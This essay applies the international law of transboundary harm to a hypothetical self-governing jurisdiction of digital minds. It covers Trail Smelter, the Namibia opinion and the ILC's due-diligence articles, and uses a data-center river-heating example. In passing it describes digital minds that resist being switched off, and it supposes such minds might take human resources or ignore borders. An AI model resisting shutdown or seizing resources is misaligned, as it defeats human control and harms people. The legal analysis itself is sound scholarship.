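# Transboundary Harm Law and Spillovers Between Human and Digital Jurisdictions

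## Separate human and digital jurisdictions, and what would cross between them

The law of transboundary harm is the part of international law that covers damage that activities in one state cause in another. It grew out of disputes over smoke, rivers and industrial accidents. Its central rule is that a state must take proper care ("due diligence") to prevent activities under its control from causing significant harm across its borders. Some writers on artificial intelligence have imagined humans living under one set of governments and digital minds under another, with the two societies still sharing rivers, air, markets and a good deal of culture. No published work appears to have applied the law of transboundary harm in full to a polity of digital minds, so anyone asking how far it would reach has to reason from rules that human states made for each other.

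A digital mind is a computer system that may have interests of its own, such as an advanced AI or a brain emulation, which is a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to think and behave as that brain does. Definitions differ. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, uses the term for computer-based systems with a capacity for subjective experience. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) argues that a system could be a person without any subjective experience, provided it has a sense of justice and can form and pursue its own idea of a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think current systems meet that test. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) holds that it is not obvious whether present or near-term AIs are conscious to some degree.

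Much of what follows does not depend on resolving this dispute. A data center warms a river by the same amount whether or not the systems running in it are conscious. The dispute matters more for deciding who may govern the data center and whether harm to those systems counts as harm.

### The proposal

Most thinking about governing digital minds assumes that humans will do the governing. The options in *Three kinds of digital minds governance*, for instance, are to prevent the creation of digital minds, to protect existing ones from mistreatment, or to integrate them into human society with rights to own property, make contracts or vote. A footnote excludes self-government by digital minds.

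The proposal for separate jurisdictions takes up that omitted possibility. It concerns digital minds that want freedom, meaning those that object to being property, resist being switched off, and ask for pay and civil rights. Digital minds content to serve would have little need for their own jurisdiction. Digital minds would have full rights and exclusive political authority in their own jurisdiction. They could visit, work or trade in human territory under some restrictions, much as foreign nationals do now, but would have no vote or other political power there. Humans would have the same exclusive authority in their jurisdiction and could still own AI systems that have no interests to respect. One version leaves Earth to humans and the rest of the reachable universe to digital minds. The proposal is a speculative sketch of a few paragraphs, and nobody has developed it into a constitution.

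The appeal of separate jurisdictions is easiest to see in elections. Software is easy to copy, and Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the copying. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that a system able to split into duplicates and merge them again may not contain a definite number of persons, so it may not be obvious how many votes it should have. Separate electorates would keep both problems out of human elections, though the digital jurisdiction would still have to solve them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also ask whether humans and artificial persons would share one constitutional order or deal with each other under something like a "law of peoples", John Rawls's name for principles of justice between distinct societies, but they leave the question unanswered.

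The sketch is open to doubt because it relies on digital minds respecting a border out of regard for norms and sovereignty, much as the United States could invade Canada but refrains. If a small, peaceful country consumed its vast resources at a rate of trillions of dollars per person while people elsewhere lived in poverty, some people would think it justifiable to pressure that country or even take some of its resources. Digital minds might come to see human use of resources the same way, especially if they could turn those resources into far more well-being than humans can.

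*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes a more sweeping sceptical argument. It argues that humans would have too little to offer much faster and more capable minds to be worth including in trade or treaties, just as humans never considered the property rights of the dodo. If that is right, no body of law would help, including the law of transboundary harm, which can define what a digital society owes its neighbours but cannot give it a reason to care. The legal questions are worth asking only on the assumption that the digital side has some such reason, whether moral or prudential.

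### Why separate government does not separate effects

In *The Age of Em*, a book about a future economy of brain emulations, the economist Robin Hanson describes in detail how humans and digital minds might live apart. The emulations crowd into a few dense, hot cities, while humans live comfortably on the margins. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book in Reason magazine, Hanson expects those cities to be nearer the poles and by the sea because computation gives off a lot of heat and needs cooling. He speculates that the first might appear in Norway. Humans would find the cities too hot to live in. The two populations would hardly mix, but the location of a digital city would still determine whose coast or river absorbs its heat.

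International law already contains the same idea. *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) is a set of draft articles with commentary by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that codifies international law. The Commission writes that "the ecological unity of the planet does not correspond to political boundaries" and that states affect each other even when their activities at home are lawful. It treats these effects as tolerable until they become significant.

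An effect of this kind, harmful or not, is a spillover. Four of them matter most between a human and a digital jurisdiction:

- **Heat.** Nearly all the electricity that computers use ends as heat, and the air or water that carries it off may carry it over a border.
- **Resource use.** Digital minds need no food, but they need power and cooling, and they may draw both from the same rivers and grids that serve human towns and farms.
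- **Economic pressure.** Digital workers who can copy themselves cheaply could push down wages and prices in human territory without leaving their own.
- **Culture.** Ideas, art, companionship and political argument produced by digital minds could change human habits and institutions.

Transboundary harm law was built around smoke and rivers, so it matters a great deal that heat and water physically cross a border while a fall in wages does not. Distance would also reduce some spillovers more than others. If digital minds lived off Earth, they would not warm anyone's river, but they could still sell services to humans and talk to them.

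### The law in outline

International law has no world legislature, so it matters where a rule comes from. A *treaty* is a written agreement that binds the parties that join it. *Custom* consists of rules that states follow in practice because they accept that the law requires it, and it binds states generally. A rule in a treaty can also be custom. For example, the 1933 Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States lists the qualities that make something a state. Only a handful of states joined it, but according to the textbook chapter *International Legal Persons*, lawyers commonly regard the list as custom, so it applies even to states that never joined.

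Two kinds of decision about particular disputes matter here. An *arbitral award* is the ruling of a tribunal that the disputing states have agreed to set up, and it binds only them. The oldest authority on transboundary harm, the Trail Smelter case between the United States and Canada, is an arbitral award. An *advisory opinion* is an international court's answer to a legal question from a body such as the UN Security Council. Unlike a judgment, it is not binding, but states and later courts give its reasoning great weight. The International Law Commission wrote its articles in the form of a treaty, but states have not adopted them as one. Lawyers use them as a careful statement of what custom may require.

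The articles also provide two terms needed for the rest of the subject. The *state of origin* is the state in whose territory, or otherwise under whose jurisdiction or control, an activity takes place. The *affected state*, which the Commission calls the "State likely to be affected", is the state where the harm occurs or is at risk of occurring. The two need not share a border. Harm means harm to persons, property or the environment.

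Both terms contain the word "state". A digital jurisdiction may not be one, and that is the first serious obstacle to applying the law.

### Three ways to bind a digital jurisdiction

To qualify as a state under the Montevideo criteria, a digital jurisdiction would need a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. One with its own land and institutions could plausibly meet the last three, but a permanent population would be harder to establish. Hanson expects most emulations to be temporary copies, deleted after one short task. If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right that such minds have no clear number, the population would also be hard to count.

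The nearest existing debate concerns small island nations threatened by rising seas. *Waterproofing Statehood* (Gliboff, 2023) examines the legal case for such a nation to survive as a "digital state". These nations have human populations but are losing their territory, whereas a digital jurisdiction would have territory but no agreed people. If international law continued to recognise a country after its land was submerged, that would show some flexibility in the criteria for statehood, but that flexibility would benefit a population whose standing nobody doubts. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that since 2022 a dozen US states have considered bills to deny AI systems legal personhood. These bills do not settle the question in international law, but a government that refuses to treat digital minds as persons at home is unlikely to recognise a country made up of them.

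**Through a host state.** The facilities might instead stand on the territory of an existing human state that has granted the minds inside them self-government. The law is clearer in this case. The International Law Commission treats territory as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction, so a state must meet the duty of prevention when a risky activity takes place on its land. The host would be the state of origin, and a neighbour could complain to it without anyone having to decide what a digital mind is.

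A host that is responsible for the discharge from a cooling system will want the power to inspect the system and shut it down, so holding the host fully responsible is hard to reconcile with full self-government for the digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman would extend oversight further, holding that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, including privately owned computers.

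The leading authority on a host that has lost control of the place is the Namibia advisory opinion, which the International Court of Justice (1971) gave at the Security Council's request. South Africa had administered Namibia, then called South West Africa, under a League of Nations mandate. The United Nations ended the mandate, South Africa stayed, and the Security Council declared its presence illegal. The Court agreed that South Africa had to leave, but held that it was still responsible for what it did there to other states. A state's liability for acts affecting others was based on "physical control of a territory, and not sovereignty or legitimacy of title". Otherwise an occupier could avoid liability by arguing that its occupation was unlawful.

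The opinion only partly settles who would be liable for harm from a digital jurisdiction. A human state that actually ran the facilities would be liable for their effects abroad, even if its claim to the land were doubtful. The opinion is harder to apply if digital minds run the place and no state does, because the Court was addressing the liability of states, and South Africa was certainly a state. The Commission's commentary has the same limit. Where a state shows that it "had been effectively ousted" from exercising its jurisdiction, responsibility passes to "the controlling State", but this passage concerns one state intervening briefly in another. If the party in control is not a state, the neighbour may have nobody to sue, since the host has lost control and the digital jurisdiction is not a state.

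One can argue by analogy that responsibility should always follow control, because whoever controls the valves can prevent the harm. That seems to be the better reading of the Court's reasoning, but it extends the opinion well past its facts. The gap may be narrower in practice, because a host that granted self-government by its own statute and still issues the water permits would struggle to show that anyone had ousted it.

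The remaining option is a treaty. Human states could conclude one with the digital jurisdiction, or the host could conclude one with its neighbours and require the digital authorities to comply. On the orthodox view, an entity that is not a state has whatever international standing states choose to give it, so a treaty could give the digital jurisdiction both legal personality and duties. The parties could also name the activities the treaty covers, as the Commission expressly leaves states free to do, and could include effects such as wage competition that the Commission's articles leave out.

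A treaty requires consent, however, which may be hardest to get where trust is lowest. The Namibia opinion would complicate matters further if digital minds, or a state acting for them, had seized the territory unlawfully. The Court told UN members not to enter treaty relations with South Africa where it purported to act for Namibia. It allowed exceptions that protected the inhabitants, such as humanitarian conventions and the registration of births, deaths and marriages. The members' duties rested on a Security Council decision about one illegal occupation. They would not apply to a digital jurisdiction founded with its host's consent, which gives its founders a practical reason to get that consent first.

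### The river example

An imagined case makes it possible to put numbers on these questions. The figures are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

A digital jurisdiction stands on the bank of a river, just upstream of a border with human territory. Its computers draw 10 gigawatts day and night, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors, or about 88 terawatt-hours a year. Nearly all of that energy becomes heat, because processors store almost none of it and do no lasting mechanical work. The design of the cooling system determines how much of the heat enters the river and how much goes into the air. The river normally carries 1,000 cubic metres of water a second, but only 200 in the dry season. People across the border drink from it, fish in it and irrigate with it.

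This section leaves open the legal status of the digital jurisdiction because the answer to a downstream country's complaint may depend on it. If a human state hosts the facilities, that state is the state of origin. If other states have recognized the digital jurisdiction as a state, the digital jurisdiction is itself the state of origin. In both cases, the downstream country is the affected state.

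The computers draw the same power all year, but in the dry season the river shrinks to a fifth of its normal flow. The Commission's articles apply to an activity as it is carried on from time to time, so one that posed no risk at the outset can come within them when conditions change. A discharge that is barely noticeable downstream in a wet month could become a legal problem by the end of a dry one, even if no processors have been added.

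## The Trail Smelter arbitration

The usual starting point for the law of transboundary harm is a dispute over a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia. Its fumes drifted into the American state of Washington, and a tribunal of three jurists ruled on the damage in 1938 and 1941. In *Pollution*, Criddle and Fox-Decent (2026) call the 1941 ruling a "canonical cornerstone" of international environmental law. The facts resemble the river example because a single large installation stood just upstream of a border and a valley carried its waste into another country.

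### From private complaints to a convention

The smelter stood in a gorge on the Columbia River, about seven miles north of the border in a straight line. In 1925 and 1927 its owner, the Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada, built two 409-foot stacks and greatly increased production. Sulphur emissions rose from about 4,700 tons a month in 1924 to nearly 10,000 in 1930, according to the tribunal's decisions, collected in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1952). The sulphur left the stacks as sulphur dioxide, a gas that damages crops and trees.

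The dispute was private at first. According to the United Nations text, a farmer named J. H. Stroh made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that its fumes were causing damage, and paid some farmers. These settlements stopped in 1928, when residents formed an association whose members could not settle without its board's consent. By then the US government had raised the matter with Canada. The two governments referred it to the International Joint Commission, a standing body they had created under a 1909 treaty on boundary waters.

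The International Joint Commission's *Injury to property in the State of Washington* (1931) put all damage up to 1 January 1932 at $350,000. The company was already spending more than $10 million on plants that would turn some of the sulphur in the fumes into acid, and it expected them to remove about 35 percent of it. The commission recommended that the company finish the plants and keep adding measures until the fumes did no damage across the border. For that purpose, "damage" meant harm that the two governments "may deem appreciable", and it excluded occasional damage caused by unusual weather, though the company would still have had to pay for that.

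The United States rejected that exclusion. In 1933 it complained that damage was continuing, and in 1935 the two governments signed a convention in which Canada agreed to pay the $350,000 and to carry out a tribunal's decisions about later damage. Canada had therefore agreed, before any hearing, to answer for a private company's fumes. In the tribunal's words, it had "assumed by the Convention an international responsibility". The tribunal still had to decide how much damage the fumes had done since 1932 and what the smelter should do about it. The convention required the tribunal to apply American law as well as international law to such questions, and to seek a solution "just to all parties concerned".

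### What Canada paid for

The United States claimed about $2.1 million, including interest, for damage since the start of 1932. In 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000 for damage up to 1 October 1937, a little under 4 percent of the claim.

| Claim | Award | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland and other land not used for timber | $62,000 | Fumes reduced crop yields and the land's rental value |
| Timberland | $16,000 | Fumes killed or weakened trees |
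| Livestock | Nothing | No proof of harm beyond the lost crops and grazing |
| Property in the town of Northport | Nothing | No proof of damage |
| Lost business | Nothing | Too indirect and remote |
| Slag in the river | Nothing | No evidence of damage |
| Violation of sovereignty | Nothing | The convention did not cover the costs claimed |

The tribunal had to estimate the harvest that fields would have produced in clean air, using gas readings, weather data and census figures for yields inside and outside the affected area. The *Trail Smelter Arbitration* text records that it also allowed an extra amount for about forty farms near the border and for a small area where the fumes had made the soil more acidic. The tribunal found no proof of damage to orchards.

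Damage to timber was harder to assess. Both sides agreed that the trees were in poor condition, but American witnesses mostly blamed the gas, while Canadian witnesses blamed insects, disease, drought, bad logging and fire. Neither government had surveyed the timber at the start of 1932, so the tribunal had to use surveys that a Canadian witness had made several years before and after. It was willing to use them because it followed American decisions that allow a victim who has proved damage to recover an approximate sum. Otherwise, a wrongdoer could escape payment because the harm was difficult to measure.

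The United States alleged that the smelter disposed of slag, the solid waste from its furnaces, in a way that let the Columbia River carry it over the border. It produced no evidence on which the tribunal could find damage. The tribunal did not decide Canada's objection that the convention covered only fumes.

The only loss the United States listed under its sovereignty claim was the money it had spent investigating the fumes. The tribunal rejected the claim because these costs were not "damage caused by the Trail Smelter", the phrase in the convention, so it did not need to decide whether the fumes had violated American sovereignty. The United States asked the tribunal to reconsider in 1941, and it refused. The award therefore gives little help to a state that objects to the intrusion itself but cannot show a measurable loss.

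The United States claimed a further $34,807 for the three years after October 1937. The tribunal examined the records of each alleged episode, including the concentration of gas, its duration, the humidity and the season. It found no proof that any of them had injured crops or trees, and awarded nothing. Emissions in 1939 were about a third of their 1930 level, so the result may reflect cleaner operation as well as the difficulty of proof.

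### The 1941 rule and where it came from

The case is famous for a rule in its second decision. A state may not send fumes across a border that injure another state's land, people or property, and it may not "permit" anyone else to do so from its territory. The rule applies only when the case is "of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury.

The word "permit" strengthens the case for holding a host state responsible for a digital jurisdiction on its land. Canada did not own the smelter, but the tribunal held it responsible in international law for the smelter's conduct and said Canada had a duty to control that conduct apart from its promises in the convention.

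The tribunal knew of no earlier international decision on air or water pollution, so it turned to US Supreme Court decisions in disputes between American states. It considered them a reasonable guide where international law contained no contrary rule and nothing peculiar to the US Constitution gave a reason to reject them.

The most important case was *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Company* (1907). Smelters in Tennessee were sending sulphurous gas into Georgia, which sued the companies after asking Tennessee for help without success. The Supreme Court treated Georgia as a "quasi-sovereign" with its own interest in its land and air, separate from its citizens' property rights. It held that Georgia could reasonably demand that people beyond its control not pollute its air on a great scale or endanger its forests and crops. The Court said it had less freedom than in a private suit to weigh that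 harm against the harm an injunction would do. Georgia was entitled to decide whether to insist on its rights, even if doing so did it more harm than good. However, the Court's eventual order against one of the companies required only enough to "diminish materially the present probability of damage". By then, the larger company had agreed to pay annual compensation.

The water cases were less favourable to the complaining state. Missouri failed to stop Illinois from polluting a tributary of the Mississippi, partly because Missouri was polluting the Mississippi in the same way. New York lost to New Jersey because equally reliable experts disagreed about whether a planned sewage discharge would pollute New York Bay. But New Jersey later stopped New York City from dumping sewage at sea near New Jersey's beaches. The requirements of serious harm and strong proof come from these cases. The Missouri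 decision could weaken the downstream country's claim in the river example if that country cools its own power stations with the same river.

A Swiss case cited in the award supplied another limit, that a neighbour cannot demand zero risk. The canton of Solothurn (Soleure in the award) sued neighbouring Aargau over a shooting range that endangered its territory, and the Federal Court stopped the shooting. Aargau then asked to resume once it had made planned safety improvements, but Solothurn wanted all danger removed. The court held that this went too far, because absolutely safe ranges existed only in mountain valleys, the communes had a federal duty to provide target practice, and a canton did not have to take more precautions near its border than in its interior.

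The tribunal's order to the smelter was stricter than its general rule. As long as conditions in the valley stayed the same, the smelter had to avoid causing any fume damage for which an American court would award compensation in a private suit, even if the damage was not of serious consequence. The tribunal did not explain the difference. Perhaps it thought that it could step in only if the harm was serious, but that once it had, it should prevent smaller harms too. Quoting only the famous sentence that states the general rule leaves out this stricter order.

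### Running a smelter by the weather

In 1938 the tribunal thought it knew too little to set permanent limits, so it ordered a trial period lasting until October 1940. It put two technical consultants in charge, the scientists Reginald Dean and Robert Swain, whom the American and Canadian governments had chosen to advise it. The consultants decided where to place instruments in both countries, and the smelter had to follow their directions about its operations.

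The tribunal also set provisional limits for the first summer. The smelter could emit no more than 100 tons of sulphur a day during two short periods when some crops and trees were especially sensitive. It also had to hold its emissions to 5 tons an hour if daytime gas readings at Columbia Gardens, between the smelter and the border, stayed above one part per million for an hour while relative humidity was at least 60 percent. That limit applied until the reading fell by half.

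Balloon and aircraft measurements supported the tribunal's earlier suspicion that higher air currents carried the gas. Witnesses for both governments had assumed that surface winds carried it down the valley, but recorders many miles apart often detected it at almost the same moment. On calm mornings, the gas spread out in a layer high above the valley, then came down in many places at once when the rising sun warmed the ground. During winter episodes, however, it usually drifted from Trail to Northport over two to eight hours.

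The permanent regime of 1941 used these findings:

1. The smelter measured wind and turbulence (roughly, how well moving air was dispersing the gas) near its stacks. Recorders at three places down the valley measured sulphur dioxide.
2. Tables gave the maximum sulphur emission for each hour, from 0 to 11 tons, according to season, time of day, wind and turbulence. With bad turbulence and an unfavourable wind, the limit was zero from 3 a.m. until three hours after sunrise.
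3. In the growing season, if the Columbia Gardens recorder showed at least 0.3 parts per million for two consecutive twenty-minute periods and the wind was unfavourable, the smelter had to cut emissions by 4 tons an hour. If turbulence was also bad, it had to stop. In winter the trigger was 0.5 parts per million for three periods.
4. In rain or snow, the smelter had to emit 2 tons an hour less.

The consultants soon clarified that the limits applied only to the roasting plants, because a literal reading would often have closed the whole smelter. The United States had wanted Canada to pay a fixed sum whenever readings passed certain levels, but the tribunal rejected this as an unnecessary burden on the smelter. It provided for compensation if damage occurred despite the smelter following the regime, but only once the two governments had arranged how to settle such claims. Either government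 could send investigators into the smelter or onto the affected land. From 1943 either could also ask for changes to the regime, and if the other refused, a panel of scientists would decide.

A regime like this could work for the river example, with the limit depending on the river's flow. Suppose the authorities allowed all 10 gigawatts of heat into the river at its normal flow. To keep the heat per cubic metre the same in the dry season, they would have to cut the allowance to a fifth, or 2 gigawatts. The other 8 would have to go into the air, or the computers would have to use less power. Stopping a smelter for a morning means losing some zinc and lead production, but stopping most of the processors in a digital jurisdiction might mean pausing most of its inhabitants. Outside officials with the consultants' powers would then be deciding how many minds could run. The jurisdiction would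 have good reason to build spare air cooling before agreeing to such a regime.

### How far the precedent carries

The famous rule did not determine who owed money. The 1938 payment rested on the convention, and the 1941 decision, which stated the rule, awarded nothing for the preceding three years. The tribunal was also told to apply American law alongside international law, and it avoided choosing between them by finding that they agreed. A sceptic could fairly say that the tribunal applied American pollution law to one smelter because two governments had agreed to it.

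Canada never disputed the general principle that a state must protect other states from harmful acts by people within its jurisdiction, and the tribunal said that Canada's duty existed apart from the convention. The award is good evidence that a duty existed in 1941, but weaker evidence of its exact content, since the tribunal took the details from the courts of one country.

The facts were also unusually simple. A smaller smelter on the American side had closed in 1921, leaving one main source in the years in dispute. It emitted one gas at issue, which automatic recorders could measure. Even so, the experts disagreed about what had killed the trees. The award contains no method for dividing responsibility among hundreds of sources. Heat released into a river by a single digital city would resemble the Trail case fairly closely, at least until other cities and power stations began using the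 same river.

The tribunal observed that an American company might one day injure Canadian interests, so both countries would benefit from compensating harm fairly and rejecting unproven claims. Criddle and Fox-Decent build on this friendly relationship. They read the case as requiring states to be good neighbours, who put up with some inconvenience but cannot use sovereignty to excuse serious harm.

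They also argue that the principle applies between hostile states, citing the *Corfu Channel* case. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters during a period of open hostility between the two countries. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning. The case shows that a court can hold an adversary liable, but the Trail regime also needed shared instruments, access for inspectors, and scientists whose decisions both sides would accept. *Corfu Channel* gives no reason to expect hostile neighbours to cooperate in this way. A digital jurisdiction that feared no comparable harm from human territory would also lack the reciprocal interest that made the Trail settlement attractive to both countries.

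### The slag returns to court

In 2004, Joseph Pakootas and Donald Michel, members of the Confederated Tribes of the Colville Reservation in Washington, revived the slag claim that had failed in 1938. They sued the smelter's owner, by then called Teck Cominco Metals, under CERCLA, an American statute on the cleanup of hazardous substances. The state of Washington and the Tribes themselves later joined the suit.

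This time there was evidence, and the trial court found that Teck had discharged about 400 tons of slag a day into the Columbia between 1930 and 1995, nearly 10 million tons in all, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Confederated Tribes of the Colville Reservation v. Teck Cominco Metals Ltd* (2025). The slag contained 255,000 tons of zinc and 7,300 tons of lead. Going by those dates, the dumping continued throughout the arbitration and for more than fifty years after it.

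The trial court held Teck liable for cleanup costs. It awarded the Tribes about $3.4 million for their investigations, $4.9 million in attorney's fees and $344,300 in interest. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, upheld the judgment in 2018. The arbitral tribunal had refused to let the United States recover its investigation costs.

The Tribes' separate claim for damage to natural resources is still open. They want compensation for the time their members could not use the river and its fish as they otherwise would have, including for cultural purposes. The trial court rejected this as a claim for cultural resources, which the statute does not cover. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit reversed and sent the claim back for trial. It held that the injury must be to a natural resource, but that the uses lost as a result can include cultural ones. In February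 2026 the court refused to rehear the case, according to the U.S. Chamber (2026), a business group that had urged a rehearing. In October 2026 the Supreme Court asked the solicitor general, who represents the federal government there, for his views on whether the Tribes can pursue these damages, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Tribal River Claims*.

The Colville plaintiffs did not need Canada's consent or a treaty to sue. People downstream of a digital jurisdiction might likewise be able to use their own courts to sue the company that runs its computers, if their legislature had passed a suitable statute and the company had assets within reach. The courts would then not have to decide whether the digital jurisdiction is a state. But if its government ran the computers itself and other countries had recognised it as a state, it could try to claim the immunity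 that states often have in foreign courts, which is not available to an ordinary private company like Teck.

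## The duty to prevent significant harm across a border

The Trail Smelter tribunal wrote its rule for fumes, but the rule has since become a general duty, often called the no-harm rule, to prevent significant harm in other states' territory. A state that hosted a digital jurisdiction would owe this duty to its neighbours even if it had signed no treaty.

### From one smelter to every state

In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm adopted a declaration on the human environment. Its Principle 21 recognises each state's right to exploit its own resources under its own environmental policies. It also makes states responsible for ensuring that activities under their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas that belong to no state, such as the high seas.

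Principle 21 is broader than the 1941 rule. It covers environmental damage from any source and mentions neither a threshold of harm nor a standard of proof. Principle 2 of the 1992 Rio Declaration repeats it with one small change: it refers to states' "environmental and developmental" policies. The Rio conference was trying to reconcile environmental protection with poorer countries' need to escape poverty, as Pemmaraju (2023) explains in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*.

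The duty to prevent significant cross-border harm became binding on states as custom, although declarations do not bind them as treaties do. The International Court of Justice confirmed that the duty was part of international law in a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, and applied it to greenhouse gases in 2025. Maljean-Dubois (2021), in *The No-Harm Principle as the Foundation of International Climate Law*, calls the duty's customary status "firmly established".

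Custom is especially useful for new technology, which usually arrives before any treaty about it. In *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, Sulyok makes this argument about proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight into space. No treaty deals specifically with that technology, but Sulyok argues that the duty of prevention limits what states may do with it even before any harm crosses a border. The same reasoning would apply to a city of digital minds.

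The International Law Commission began work on the details of this duty in 1978. In 1992 it separated prevention from compensation, so its 2001 articles deal with what a state must do before harm occurs.

### Which activities the duty covers

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) apply to activities that international law does not prohibit, that take place under a state's authority, and that risk causing significant harm abroad through their physical consequences.

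The rule is limited to activities that international law allows so that a neighbour can demand precautions without having to show that the activity is illegal. The neighbour can still argue later that the activity is illegal, for instance under some future treaty limiting AI development. A state that neglects its precautions may be held responsible for that failure, but the failure does not make the activity itself illegal.

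The state's authority can rest on territory, jurisdiction or control. Territory settles most cases. A state also has jurisdiction over ships that fly its flag, so a floating data center on the high seas would normally have a state of origin. Control covers cases where a state runs a place unlawfully, as South Africa ran Namibia. A draft commentary that the International Law Commission circulated in June 2001 referred to a host state that another state has "effectively ousted", but the final commentary omits that passage, so the Namibia opinion is the stronger authority for tying responsibility to control.

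The harm must also occur in a place that another state governs, which can include its ships and platforms at sea. This is narrower than Principle 21. If a floating digital city warmed a patch of open ocean and affected no state's people, property or waters, the articles would not apply.

Risk means the probability of an accident combined with the size of the harm it would cause. An activity is covered if it is very likely to cause significant harm, or if it has a small chance of causing a disaster. A very small chance of merely significant harm is not enough. The Commission gives no formula, but multiplying probability by harm shows why a remote disaster can matter as much as routine damage. A 1 percent yearly chance of $10 billion in damage has the same expected cost as a certain $100 million in damage each year. The definition mentions accidents, but the articles appear to cover routine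 discharges too, since the Commission repeatedly relies on Trail Smelter, where the fumes were an ordinary by-product.

The test for risk is what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, whatever the operator believed. States argued for years about how much knowledge to expect of a government. According to Pemmaraju, who led the last stage of the drafting, the background was the gas disaster at Bhopal, India, at a chemical plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide. Developing countries did not want to answer for risks that foreign companies managed and they themselves could not assess. In 1989 Julio Barbosa, then in charge of the draft, proposed that a state should be accountable only if it knew of the activity or had the means of knowing. He later proposed presuming that knowledge unless evidence showed otherwise, which did not satisfy developing countries either.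 In the final commentary, the state "must know or should have known" of the risk. A small country that hosted a digital jurisdiction might be unable to follow its engineering, but ignorance would protect the country only if a properly informed observer would also have missed the danger.

Harm is significant if it is more than detectable, though it need not be serious or substantial. This threshold is lower than the "serious consequence" of Trail Smelter. The harm must do real damage to something such as health, industry, property, farming or the environment, and the damage must be measurable by factual and objective standards. The Commission concedes that "significant" is ambiguous and involves a value judgment, which can change as people come to value a resource more. A rise of a tenth of a degree in a river's temperature may be detectable without being significant. The harm would be significant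 if the warmer water killed fish or forced a downstream power station to shut down for lack of cool water.

### The physical consequences test

The requirement of physical consequences is the main limit on which spillovers the articles cover. The Commission adopted it to keep the subject within "a manageable scope" and to exclude harm from a state's monetary, socio-economic or similar policies. A government that devalues its currency may bankrupt exporters in a neighbouring country, but the articles give the neighbouring government no claim. The Commission excluded such harm for practical reasons, without deciding that economic harm is trivial or always lawful.

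A physical link must connect the activity to its effects abroad, and those effects must arise from the nature of the activity itself. The International Law Commission's June 2001 draft was more explicit, requiring the consequence to arise "in response to a natural law" and "not from an intervening policy decision". The Commission dropped both phrases from the final commentary, so they help explain the test but are not part of it. It kept its example of a weapons stockpile. The articles cover the danger that stored explosives will blow up by accident, because that danger comes from the properties of the explosives, but they do not cover the danger that the owner will use the weapons in a war.

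The link has to be physical, but the resulting loss can be financial. If warm water from the digital jurisdiction kills the fish in a downstream fishery, the owners' lost income counts. If the digital jurisdiction invents a cheap substitute for fish and the fishery closes, the owners may lose just as much money, but the articles do not apply.

Miller argues in *Pandemic as Transboundary Harm* that the underlying principle applies beyond environmental damage, and that regulatory failures in China might have violated it if they caused the COVID-19 pandemic. But a virus still crosses a border physically, in people's bodies. Miller's argument would therefore be much more useful to a country whose people fell ill from something a digital jurisdiction released than to one whose workers lost their jobs to digital competitors.

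### How much care a state owes

The state of origin must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm or, failing that, to minimize the risk. This is a duty of conduct, so a state that takes proper care meets it even if harm follows. Whether the state should still pay for the harm is a separate question.

The standard is still demanding. Maljean-Dubois quotes a 2011 opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which described due diligence as a duty "to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost". According to the International Law Commission, a state needs laws, officials and money to supervise dangerous activities. It must require prior authorization for these activities and for major changes to them, such as extra production capacity, which would presumably include extra processors. It must also keep checking for activities that have become risky and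 follow scientific developments. After a Sandoz plant polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland acknowledged that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry carefully enough.

The care a state owes also depends on what it can do. In the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, the United States claimed that Britain had failed in its duties as a neutral country during the American Civil War, when a British shipyard built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy. Britain defined due diligence as "such care as Governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns". The United States wanted care in proportion to the importance of the matter and to "the dignity and strength of the power which is to exercise it". The Commission thinks the tribunal leaned towards the American standard. The tribunal objected that Britain's approach overlooked a government's duty to amend its laws when they were inadequate.

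Under the British standard, a digital jurisdiction might have to do almost nothing, because the care its inhabitants ordinarily took at home could be none. They would not drink from the river or fish in it, so they might never have needed a rule about water temperature.

The American standard would be demanding for minds that could model the river hour by hour, watch every outlet and redesign a cooling system in an afternoon, because they would have few excuses for missing a danger. The Commission's commentary also sets a higher standard for states with advanced economies and institutions, although it still requires basic vigilance from poorer states. Maljean-Dubois adds that the standard rises as scientific knowledge grows.

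Even a highly capable state of origin would not have to guarantee that no harm occurs, because it does not bear the risk of consequences that nobody could foresee. Human judges might struggle to decide what far more capable minds should have foreseen. If a human state hosted the digital jurisdiction, the court would have to choose whether to consider the host's abilities or those of the minds inside, which might be far greater. A sensible court might ask what the host could have required those minds to do, since the Commission expects the operator of an activity to bear the cost of prevention.

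### Assessing, notifying and consulting

A state's care for its neighbours is easier to check when it takes the form of procedure. The articles, as the International Law Commission explained them in its draft commentary, set out these steps:

1. **Assessment.** Before authorizing the activity, the state of origin assesses the harm it could do to people, property and the environment abroad.
2. **Notification.** If there is a risk of significant harm, it notifies the states likely to be affected and sends them the technical information. It then waits up to six months for their response before deciding.
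3. **Consultation.** Any of the states can ask for talks about preventive measures. They agree on a time frame at the start and must negotiate in good faith.
4. **Balancing of interests.** The states look for a solution that is fair in light of the risks, costs and benefits to each.
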